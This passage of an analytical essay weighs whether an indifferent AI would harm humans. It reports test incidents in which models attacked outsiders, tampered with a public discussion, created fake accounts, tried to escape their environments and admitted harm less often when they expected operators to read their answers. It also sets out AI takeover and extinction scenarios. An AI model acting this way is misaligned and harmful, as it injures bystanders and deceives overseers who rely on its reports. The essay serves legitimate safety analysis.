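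Under the earlier scoring rule, *D* + *eH*, if a model gives weight *e* to harming one person and thinks that the person is real with probability *p*, the expected harm lowers its plan's score by *pe*. Judging by Mythos 5's answers, the clarifications in this replay raised *p* a good deal. If *e* had been large enough to affect the decision, the model should have attacked less often. It attacked in practically every run anyway, so a small *e* could have gone unnoticed.

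The replay therefore suggests that either the harm carried very little weight or the model didn't apply its knowledge when choosing what to do. The second explanation is plausible because, depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than when someone asks a direct question.

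When models did consider harm, they often found reasons to dismiss it. In one run, Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was active in a public discussion it was about to tamper with, but decided that the discussion was "presumably staged". An AI that gave people no weight would have no need to convince itself that they weren't real. This is some evidence that the model still had some concern for people, or at least had learned a rule against hurting them. But training could also have taught it to write acceptable-looking reasons that don't affect its choices. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise, so its statements depended partly on who it thought would see them.

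The position of the information may also have mattered. In replays of the earlier incident, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that it could interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. AISI's clarifications were in a summary, so they also fell further back as the model kept working. But the instruction not to attack was in the same summary, and it stopped the model in 22 of 25 runs. The model evidently gave more weight to that instruction than to the fact that it had a human victim.

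This is only partly reassuring for someone worried about an indifferent AI. Orders protect people from such an AI only if someone has foreseen the harm and forbidden it, and only while the AI still follows orders.

### How far the cases generalise

The agents' assigned tasks were attacks, so these runs are a poor guide to ordinary work. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing, and found no other cases as severe as its four. It also found that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But few of those transcripts would have involved an agent with both a reason and an opportunity to attack outsiders. When AISI's tests gave Mythos 5 both, it acted out of bounds in about a fifth of runs.

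Similar behaviour occurs in simulations of more ordinary jobs. Anthropic gave models software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of their assigned computing environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

None of the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment involved an attempt to gain lasting power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between agents. In the AISI incident, too, the fake accounts and the attempt to discredit the student were meant to get malicious code accepted, and the code was meant to get the flag.

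Newer models have generally attacked less, but not always. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also classified the reasons the models gave for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with it |
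|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's figure of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same priorities might overcome the practical barriers. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly wrote that the responses to its commands were fabricated. It may have been more willing to attack because it thought nobody could get hurt.

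The newest Claude models may have had low rates because they recognised the test. They wrote about the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, which raised it in only 2 per cent of runs.

Training can also make models more likely to attack outsiders. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment, in an incident that affected the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the incident, with a task that no model could complete honestly. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated company. Researchers also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating to earn rewards, and that version attacked the company in 38 per cent of runs.

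## The logged forest and other comparisons with human conduct

No AI has yet had the power to take the land and energy that people live on. Humans have long had that power over other animals, so many writers look to human conduct for clues to how a powerful AI might treat people. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an AI researcher says one of the basic arguments for worry is that people's mental abilities let them outcompete other species for resources, many species died out, and AI systems could do the same to people.

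*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compares a human city to an anthill in the path of a new motorway. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines an orangutan in a rainforest that people are clearing. He asks whether it would comfort the orangutan to hear that more intelligent creatures are automatically kinder.

### Why the logger stops

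The logger gains nothing from the animals' deaths and would get just as much timber if they all left before the trees came down.

Whether a species dies out depends on how far the logging goes and where else the species lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forest covers 1,000 hectares and each hectare holds timber worth $10,000. The first hectare, beside the road, costs $20 to log, and each further hectare costs $20 more than the last. The 500th costs $10,000, so the logger stops there. Ten thousand monkeys live spread evenly through the forest, and another 10,000 of the same species live in a different forest. A species of frog lives only in the 100 hectares farthest from the road.

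About 5,000 monkeys lose their homes and probably die, but both monkey populations survive and the frogs are unharmed. If better machines halve the cost of logging, cutting the whole forest becomes profitable, even though the logger's attitude to the animals hasn't changed. The local monkey population then disappears and the frog becomes extinct. The monkey species survives only because of the other forest.

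An indifferent agent leaves alone whatever isn't worth the effort of taking, but better technology can change what is worth taking. People live nearly everywhere, so they could lose a great deal of land without dying out. But if they lost the whole planet, they would have no equivalent of the monkeys' other forest.

Real cases often mix several kinds of harm. Tegmark says people wiped out the West African black rhino because they had other plans for its habitat and its horns. A farmer who wants the land would be satisfied if the rhinos left, but a poacher needs the rhino's body. The farmer is like an AI that covers cropland with solar panels, while the poacher is closer to the AI in Yudkowsky's remark about atoms.

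### Individuals, populations and species

The West African black rhino was a subspecies, and other black rhinos survive. Its loss therefore counts as the death of every animal in one group, but not the extinction of a species.

By August 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the best-known list of threatened species, had classified 927 species as having gone extinct since 1500, according to a reply to Raemon's *How many species has humanity driven extinct?* (2025). This is a tiny share of the millions of species on Earth. The count is cautious, because the IUCN tries hard to avoid declaring a species extinct by mistake and has assessed only a small part of the world's species.

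Declines in population look much worse. The conservation group WWF reported in 2020 that more than 20,000 monitored populations of mammals, birds, amphibians, reptiles and fish had shrunk by an average of 68 per cent since 1970, according to Slashdot's *Wildlife In 'Catastrophic Decline' Due To Human Destruction, Scientists Warn*. That figure is the average of the declines in each population, not the share of all animals lost. If a population of ten loses nine animals and a population of 1,000 loses none, the average decline is 45 per cent, though fewer than one animal in 100 has died. Tegmark cites a loss of 83 per cent of wild mammals, which also refers to the quantity of animals rather than the number of species.

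A species can lose most of its members without going extinct. If the human population fell by 68 per cent, more than five billion people would be gone, but humanity would still count as a surviving species. The record of animal extinctions suggests that a species as widespread as ours would probably survive a more powerful neighbour, but the decline in animal populations suggests that a great many people might die.

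### Horses and cattle

Some people reply that humans haven't killed all the cows. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers that horse numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares put the fall at more than 80 per cent from a peak around 1910. Horse numbers fell this far even though horses were still useful for some farm work and for sport. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a similar collapse in human numbers would be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

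Little in their earlier history suggested this would happen. In a Hoover Institution conversation, Matthew Lowenstein describes how, for a long time, growing prosperity and better technology gradually increased demand for horses. Someone who extended that trend into the age of the car would have been badly wrong. Similarly, the fact that today's AI systems depend on human engineers and electricians is weak evidence that later ones will.

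However, the fall in horse numbers doesn't directly imply that humans would die, because owners decide how many horses to breed. If 4 per cent of a herd died each year and nobody bred replacements, the herd would shrink by 80 per cent in about 40 years without anyone killing a horse, though Yudkowsky and Soares say that horse deaths also rose massively. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so their numbers wouldn't fall just because an AI had no work for them. The AI would also have to take away something they needed, prevent births or kill them.

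Cattle are still useful to people, largely because, Soares argues, nobody yet knows how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. If people learn to grow meat in factories, cattle numbers may collapse too. Until then the species is secure, but its members live and die at their owners' convenience. Humans in the equivalent position would survive, but unpleasantly and without control.

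Soares says the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them around. An indifferent AI would not have that reason to keep people. Even an AI that enjoyed having people around might prefer something else it could make from the same materials.

### What the decline of monkeys predicts

In one online discussion, a reader asked why anyone should treat catastrophe as the default when an AI might just as well cooperate. A commenter replied that humans never set out to destroy the habitats of monkeys and apes. They had other uses for the land, and they didn't let the animals slow them down until they had taken "like 96% of everything". Even then, conservation was controversial. (The 96 per cent seems to be a figure of speech.)

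Greenblatt objected that people do make small sacrifices for monkeys. People spend more than a billionth of their resources on monkeys, and a billionth is only about $100,000 a year. If an AI cared about humans as slightly, he thought, that would probably prevent literal extinction. On this reading, the comparison predicts that many people would die and the rest would lose control of their future. Another participant agreed and mentioned an estimate that humans had reduced monkey populations by 90 per cent. The estimate came from an AI, with no supporting data, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

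The first commenter answered that monkeys' survival would be reassuring only if the comparison were exact, and that an AI might well be less kind than people are. Greenblatt tentatively agreed that an AI would be less kind, but still thought extinction was less likely than not. In a May 2024 comment on *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, he had similarly suggested that an AI might be at least slightly kind, since humans probably wouldn't kill all the aliens they met.

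Greenblatt's objection is a good one against anyone who uses the monkeys to predict extinction, but it depends on some humans caring about the monkeys. A strictly indifferent AI would not make even a small effort at conservation, so the only relevant comparison is with monkeys that live where nobody has found it worthwhile to clear the trees.

### Cooperation, avoidance and being ignored

The forest is one of many relationships between strong and weak species, and most of the others do less damage. Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, argues that agents with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three arrangements:

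- **Mutualism**, where each side benefits. People could wipe out a great many bees, but they need them to pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find it easier to catch rodents there.
- **Avoidance**, where fighting costs more than staying away. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a diver who sees jellyfish usually just goes somewhere else.
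- **Indifference**, where one side pays the other no attention. People rarely give any thought to plankton.

Brennan-Marquez concludes that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Brennan-Marquez allows that cooperation might look like domestication, with AIs "farming" humans for whatever they could provide, but argues that this need not be a catastrophe, since Bengal cats, for example, no longer have to search for food. Many people would still count such a life as disempowerment. Whether an AI would enter such an arrangement at all depends on what people could offer that machines couldn't supply with fewer resources.

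Brennan-Marquez argues that even if an AI were far more capable than any animal, that alone would give us no reason to expect more catastrophes than we see among existing species. Greater capability would make it easier for the AI to get rid of people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them.

This reply works when the stronger side wants nothing that the weaker side has. Suppose removing a group takes 100 units of effort and avoiding it takes 20. If technology cuts both to a tenth, removal takes 10 and avoidance takes 2, so avoidance is still the better choice. But suppose the group also occupies land that is worth 30 units of effort to the stronger side, which gives up the land by staying away. Avoidance then means a total loss of 50, compared with 100 for removal. After the same improvement in technology, the loss is 32 for avoidance and 10 for removal. Greater capability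 has made removal the better choice because it reduced the effort each option takes but not the value of the land.

Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI short of energy might find a better source instead of seizing ours. That would protect people if the AI needed only a fixed amount. An AI with an open-ended goal would want both sources, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's region model, so it would still give up 30 by leaving people alone.

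The large number of peaceful relationships is less reassuring for the same reason. Brennan-Marquez notes that the ocean species people avoid or ignore vastly outnumber the mammals people have ever encountered. But most of those ocean species live where people have little use for the space. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that people have also been indifferent to many rainforest species, with very bad results. Whether indifference harms a species depends on what people want from the place where it lives, which is why it is deadly to orangutans but harmless to plankton.

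So for each comparison, it helps to ask why the animals are still there.

| Animals | Main reason they survive | Whether it would protect people from an indifferent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | People like them | No |
| Cattle and bees | People find them useful | Only while the AI needed people |
| Jellyfish | Avoiding them is easier than removing them | Only while the same was true of people |
| Plankton | People have little use for most of the water they live in | Only if the AI had little use for what people need |
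| Monkeys in remote forest | Clearing the forest doesn't pay | Only while taking more of the Earth didn't pay |

### Differences that make people less safe

Human destruction of nature has some limits, because people need crops, clean water and breathable air, and they suffer if they damage too much of the living world. Machines need none of these things. Tegmark imagines an AI removing the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, though he thinks people would be much more likely to die from a side effect they couldn't foresee.

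People also use only a thin layer of the planet. Loggers, for example, take the trees and leave the ground. *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* argues that an AI with an unlimited appetite could want the ground as well, since there are millions of tons of rock and magma beneath each square metre of usable surface. It might take the Earth apart for material to build structures around the sun, and then neither remote forests nor anything else living here would survive. This is a claim about what physics permits an extremely advanced AI to do, and humans have done nothing comparable to animals.

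There would also be no conservationists once an indifferent AI had taken over from humans, unless other AIs with different goals shared power with it. Even human conservation is less reassuring than it sounds. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people who love nature might still rid it of malarial mosquitoes and the cruellest parasites if they could. An AI with a similar attitude to humanity might preserve a version of it edited to suit the AI. In the comments on his essay, Soares says he would not count a copy like that as human survival.

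Most animals also pose no threat to human power. Monkeys can't build a rival civilisation, but people who had built one superintelligence might build another. A commenter on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* therefore proposes a grimmer comparison. Perhaps a dozen human-like species have lived in the last several million years, and ours is the only one left. The commenter overstates the case by saying that we outcompeted, displaced and extinguished all the others, since our species is only about 300,000 years old and many of them had died out long before it appeared. The Neanderthals are a better example, though some of their genes survive in people living today.

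### Differences that make people safer

Loggers have to go to a forest for timber, but an AI might find most of its energy and materials in space. If moving there were easy and staying on Earth brought little benefit, the AI might leave people alone, as loggers leave monkeys alone in remote forest. But the AI would have to start on Earth, and its first factories and power plants could compete with people for land and energy before it could reach resources in space.

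People are also much harder to displace than orangutans, because people live in deserts, on islands and in the Arctic, and can grow food in new places, plan for shortages and organise resistance. They could bargain with an AI in language, which no animal has been able to do with humans. How far these abilities would help would depend on how much stronger the AI was.

Many versions of the comparison assume that the more intelligent side always wins. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that this is the right lesson, because the cleverest animal in a place doesn't usually control everything around it. Humans seem to be the exception because they crossed some threshold that no other animal has crossed. There may be another such threshold between humans and future AIs, but the paper treats this as an open question and sees no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident of it. The doubt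 concerns the third question in the chain, whether an AI would succeed in taking what it wanted, so it offers no reassurance about what would happen to people if the AI did succeed.

*The Singularity Controversy* assumes that the more intelligent side wins, and also suggests that a wider intelligence gap may make that side more indifferent to the other. People tend to care more about apes than ants. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, we can't infer how much an AI would care about us from the size of the gap.

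People choose how to build and train AIs, whereas orangutans have no influence over what loggers value. This makes an indifferent AI less likely, but one would be just as dangerous if it were built.

### Why animals cannot supply the odds

Loggers have destroyed orangutans without hating them, by cutting down the rainforests they live in. This one case refutes the claim that a capable agent must hate its victims to destroy them. So we can't conclude that an AI would have no reason to harm us just because it wouldn't be angry with us.

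Getting a probability from such cases is much harder, because the result depends on which ones we choose. The case of the Neanderthals suggests extinction, that of horses a collapse in numbers, and that of plankton hardly any effect. Averaging them would not help unless we knew how closely each resembled humans' situation with a powerful AI.

Adding more species to the comparison doesn't solve this problem either. If 1,000 powerful species had each taken over a planet, we could count how often their weaker neighbours died out. But humans are the only such species we have, so every example reflects the same needs, the same limited reach and the same affection for some animals but not others. An AI could differ from humans in all three.

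The comparison with logging does show how we could work out the answer if we knew more about the AI. A logger stops where clearing the next hectare would cost more than its timber is worth. For an indifferent AI, we would compare what it would gain by using the land, air and sunlight that people need with what it would have to give up to take them.

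## What sparing humans would cost an AI, and whether slight concern would pay for it

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would find it worthwhile to take nearly everything they need. It would burn the forests even if space offered far more energy, as in the region model he developed with Benson-Tilsen. The energy from the forests could help it think faster or launch spacecraft sooner, and so reach more galaxies before the expansion of space carries them out of range.

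How much the AI would gain depends on what it already has. The living matter on the world's land holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules, using Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure of a hundred million joules per square metre. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts and the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts. The living matter could therefore run today's economy for about 40 years, but the Sun emits that much energy in about 40 millionths of a second. An AI still building its first power plants might want the forests for fuel, while one that had enclosed the Sun would gain almost nothing from them.

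Soares has another argument that doesn't depend on the forests. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures nearly all its light. Earth would then freeze, whether or not the AI wanted anyone dead. If the shell sat between the Sun and Earth, its infrared waste heat might keep the planet warm, but plants can't grow by infrared light, so people would still lose their food.

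His opponents largely agree that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone. Greenblatt writes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that this would happen, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, but he disputes that AIs would have no motive to spare people. How strong that motive would have to be depends on how much an AI would lose by sparing them.

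### The price of sunlight

At Earth's distance, the Sun's light spreads over a sphere with a radius *d* of 149.6 million km and an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with a radius *R* of 6,371 km, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². Dividing the second area by the first gives Earth's share of the light:

(*R*/2*d*)² = (6,371 km / (2 × 149.6 million km))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that light with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would give it. His whole fortune would cover fewer than three billion payments of $77, and there are far more things than that he could spend the money on.

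Yudkowsky was answering people who think AIs will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. He points out that Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. An AI that did want people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to spare them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies would need 800 gigawatts, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight falling on Earth.

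This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on how small the share is, because an AI has no reason to give up even a tiny share of the Sun's output for something it doesn't want. But the size of the share does determine how much the AI would have to care about people to spare them. Only an AI that cared a great deal would give up half the Sun's output, while one that cared very little might give up one part in 2.2 billion.

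Keeping Earth lit could take more sunlight than Earth receives, because the Sun is much wider than Earth and light reaches us from its whole disc. If the AI built its shell halfway between the Sun and Earth, a simple gap would have to be about 700,000 km across to give Earth its normal daylight. The gap would let out about 5.5 millionths of the Sun's output, which would raise the request in Yudkowsky's comparison from $77 to more than $900,000. Most of that light would miss Earth, though, and the AI could recover most of the loss with extra collectors farther out.

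### The price of delay

The sunlight would hardly matter to an AI that was going to spread through space, since Ord estimates that the galaxies within reach contain at least 10²¹ stars. It would lose more by starting late than by giving up the sunlight. Its first factories and power plants would be on Earth, and building them as fast as possible would probably ruin the human habitat. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called damage to the climate from rapid industrialisation a more plausible and more important danger than a Dyson sphere. To avoid that damage, the AI would have to build more slowly, or move its industry off the planet before expanding it.

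Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by something closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Neither gives a detailed model of which projects would have to wait.

Because space is expanding, each year of such a delay would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, even for something leaving here at the speed of light. Ord calculates that the region we can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year per year. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about three times 1 / 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. That is about 3 galaxies a year out of 20 billion.

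| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | About one part in a trillion |
| 1 month | About one part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | About one part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | About one part in a billion |

Christiano put the extra resources an AI could get by killing everyone at between a trillionth and a billionth of the total. That range covers delays from about two days to five years, so his estimate and Greenblatt's would hold even if the timing were far off. Christiano also thought that if AI progress were as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the delay might last only hours or days, in which case the AI would give up even less by sparing people.

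Ord's figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. The share lost to a given delay is much the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light.

Ord concludes that a civilisation need not rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster, or raised the chance of success by as much. In absolute terms, though, each second of delay loses thousands of stars. Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, also describes the loss in absolute terms, as an enormous number of happy lives that nobody will live, but concludes that safety matters more than speed. An AI could judge the loss from sparing people in relative or absolute terms, and much of the dispute about slight concern depends on which it would use.

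### Earth, bodies or copies

"Sparing people" could mean at least three things. Greenblatt puts them in order of cost:

- **Preserving Earth**, by avoiding catastrophic damage to the environment, would probably cost less than a billionth of the AI's resources.
- **Keeping people alive in shelters**, while the AI boiled the oceans and destroyed everything else that lives here, would cost less than that.
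- **Keeping only uploads**, which are working digital copies of people's brains, might cost about a trillionth, or even less.

An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources could therefore keep the copies but probably not the planet. Whether that would count as survival depends on the definition. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would still object to it after thinking it over. Soares says that, as far as he can see, every plausible continuation of humanity after such a takeover involves something he would call death.

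In the discussion under Greenblatt's post, one participant thought an AI might upload people without asking, because it believed it knew what they would choose after a month's thought. The participant added that uploading would leave the AI with more options, since it could store the copies and rebuild the solar system later. Greenblatt doubted this, because keeping people's bodies alive wouldn't take many more resources and he expected an AI that did so to be motivated mainly by satisfying people's own preferences. His answer is convincing for an AI with that motive, but an AI that merely wanted some record of humanity would have no reason to use the extra resources.

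### Whether an AI would care even slightly

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano observed that people would pay much more than that for minor causes such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI wouldn't care about people at all.

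Greenblatt expects that AIs could easily acquire a small preference for respecting the wishes of existing intelligent beings, even if developers worked on alignment only as much as was good for business. Humans have such a preference to some degree, although nobody designed them to. He also thinks that others might compensate an AI for keeping people alive, which would give it a reason to do so even if it didn't care about them.

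One commenter replied that this generalises from a single example. Minds that develop under other conditions will have other desires, so we shouldn't expect an AI to share a particular human value unless we can explain how it would acquire it. They also asked why developers couldn't solve the alignment problem by amplifying a little concern, if it came so easily.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up a concern for human freedom from the text it learned from. People pick up minor concerns from almost anything they come across, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past. They argue that if an AI did acquire preferences from whatever its text mentioned, it would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless it was somehow biased towards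 the things people speak of fondly. They also doubt that such a preference would survive once the AI began to reflect and modify itself.

The remark about Hell is less worrying for current language models, because developers do bias them towards things people like. That training might give a model some real concern for people, or only a habit of writing as if it cared. We can't tell which from the replays of Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer, because sparing the maintainer meant giving up a route to the flag. An AI might be unwilling to fail a task to spare someone, but still accept a delay of a few seconds. To test for slight concern, researchers would have to offer a model a harmless method that was almost as good as the harmful one.

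There are reasonable grounds to expect some AIs to care slightly about people, but none strong enough to rely on. Even an AI that sincerely preferred that people survive might not give up anything to make that happen.

### A slight preference or a share of the budget

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that caring slightly about people is different from giving them a small share of one's resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you don't spend 1 per cent of your fruit budget on apples. You buy only peaches, unless you want some variety. If preserving Earth required giving up one galaxy, the AI would lose a hundred billion stars, which is an enormous amount even if it is only a billionth of what the AI can reach.

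Another commenter suggested that most AIs might prefer a world with people in it to an otherwise identical world without them, because people are so central to their training data. But the matter that supports people has other uses. The commenter estimated that a kilogram of advanced computer could perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second, and that a person would need about 100 times their own weight in supporting material to live in minimal comfort. Used as a computer, the material for one person could perform more operations in a second than all of today's computers could in about three billion years.

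At 8,000 kg each, eight billion people would need 64 trillion kg of material, which is only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass.

Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to spend roughly a billionth to a trillionth of one's resources, however large those resources turned out to be. He agreed that an AI might have a preference too weak for it to give up a galaxy, and that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of all matter would not keep people alive. But he didn't think every advanced mind would be like that. He argued that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

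The disagreement is partly about how quickly extra resources lose their value. Suppose an AI has *G* galaxies, and compare two scoring rules:

- Linear returns: the score is *G*, plus *w* if people survive.
- Diminishing returns: the score is ln *G*, plus *w* if people survive. (Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of *G* adds the same amount.)

If *w* is one millionth for both AIs and each has a single galaxy, each would give up at most about a millionth of it to save everyone, so the two would seem equally concerned about people. Now suppose each has 20 billion galaxies and must give up one to spare people, roughly what it would lose from a four-month delay.

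| | Lost by sparing people | Gained | Decision | Most it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear returns | 1 | 0.000001 | Takes the galaxy | A millionth of a galaxy |
| Diminishing returns | 0.00000000005 | 0.000001 | Spares people | 20,000 galaxies |

The first AI is like the shopper with the peaches. As it gains resources, the most it will devote to people stays the same, so they get a shrinking share. The second AI will always devote up to the same share of its resources to people, which is the kind of concern Greenblatt has in mind.

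Yudkowsky thinks that a single preference without a limit, among the many an AI might have, would be enough to make it enclose the whole Sun. But the AI in the second row also does better with every extra galaxy, and it would enclose the Sun except for the light that people needed. An AI would refuse people even a tiny share only if extra resources kept helping it so much that the last galaxy was worth more to it than everyone's survival.

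A single preference with linear returns could have that effect. A participant in the discussion with Greenblatt thought a superintelligence was especially unlikely to be insensitive to scale in the way humans are, because this would badly weaken many of its general abilities. Greenblatt thought it was far from obvious that advanced minds would value resources linearly.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives some support to his side. It says AIs could quite plausibly turn out to have unintended motives that take few resources to satisfy, such as wanting a grader to give them high scores. An AI like that would have little use for another galaxy, except perhaps to protect its scores.

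In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommended that developers train AIs to be very risk averse. In expected-utility theory, an agent is averse to gambles over resources exactly when each additional unit is worth less to it than the last. If this training worked, an AI would therefore sacrifice less by leaving people their share.

The same connection makes the argument less reassuring after a takeover. The AIs we would most like to have in charge are the least likely to attempt one. AIs with linear returns have more reason to gamble on seizing everything, so they would probably be overrepresented among those that had tried and won.

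Even an AI that divides its resources among the things it cares about might care about too many for people's share to be enough. One commenter imagined an AI that gave a little to each of a nearly endless list of causes. If it divided its resources equally among a million causes, people would get a millionth, enough to cover 5,000 years of delay. With a trillion causes, their share would cover less than two days, and a month's delay would take about 17 times that share.

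The commenter who compared peaches and apples also thought that slight concern could fail to last through a long project, because at each new decision the AI might choose something it likes better. If it has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its plan to save Earth at each of 500 independent decisions, the chance that it never changes its mind is less than 1 per cent. This problem arises for an AI whose choices are partly random, but one that could commit to a plan at the start would avoid it.

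### Altered versions of humanity

An AI that was willing to devote resources to humans might still use them for something other than keeping people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares object to treating concern for humans as a single quantity. An AI's preferences interact, so one that wanted to keep humans might also want to change them.

Even without such interference, the AI would have to interpret its own preference. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Or it might put people's digitised brains into a simulation and not intervene, so that the first person to master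 the system became a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how wide the range of possibilities is, and don't predict any of them.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that if small motives matter, harmful ones count too. An AI might have a faint wish to make Earth beautiful, law-abiding or free of cancer, and satisfy it in a way that killed everyone. Greenblatt answered that keeping people alive elsewhere would still take few resources, even if the AI did something else with the planet. An AI could then remake Earth and still save its people, but only if it wanted to do both.

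Greenblatt also described a kind of concern that would rule out most of these outcomes, namely respect for what existing beings actually want. He expected that humans who came across aliens on their own planet would not do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death. Another commenter replied with a race of aliens whose conventional morality told them to turn themselves and their children into paperclips, and predicted that many humans would demand that someone intervene by force.

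The paperclip example shows that human respect for others' wishes has limits, but it is a poor model of our case. Humans would intervene there to save lives and stop a practice they found monstrous. People asking an AI not to kill them would be making a simple request that a superintelligence could easily understand. In a very large share of the outcomes that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, people also remain alive, at least for a while. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that slight concern would give people a good future than to expect extinction.

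### Impatience and rivalry

The calculations based on cosmic resources assume a patient AI, but Greenblatt and Christiano both mention AIs that discount the future heavily. An AI that valued each year 5 per cent less than the year before would lose about 0.4 per cent of everything it valued by waiting a month. That is about 250 million times the loss to a patient AI, and far more than the billionth of its resources that a slightly concerned AI might give up to spare humans.

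An impatient AI would also mainly want resources it could use soon, and the nearest are on Earth. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, anything a thousand years away is worth practically nothing, so distant galaxies would hardly count. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely. The AI would gain less from resources it had to wait for, and would be readier to accept a deal with people in the meantime.

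Even a patient AI could lose more than a little time by sparing Earth. Christiano mentions one that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. It would have to give up that goal to spare the planet, and the 20 billion galaxies wouldn't make up for the loss.

Rivalry could make AIs lose more by sparing humans, even if they were patient and wanted only more galaxies. Suppose two AIs are equally strong, and each doubles its industry every month. If one delays its growth by a month to protect people, its rival becomes twice its size, and the delayed AI's share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. If they later divide the universe in the same proportion, it will have lost a sixth of the universe by waiting. A single AI with no rivals would lose one part in 60 billion from the same delay.

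If both AIs waited, each would keep its half, and together they would lose only that one part in 60 billion. But each would have to trust the other to keep an agreement to spare people. Greenblatt lists a race between AIs that can't coordinate as one of the cases in which slight concern would fail to protect people, and Christiano thought conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, a slightly concerned AI would lack one of the main reasons not to spare people.

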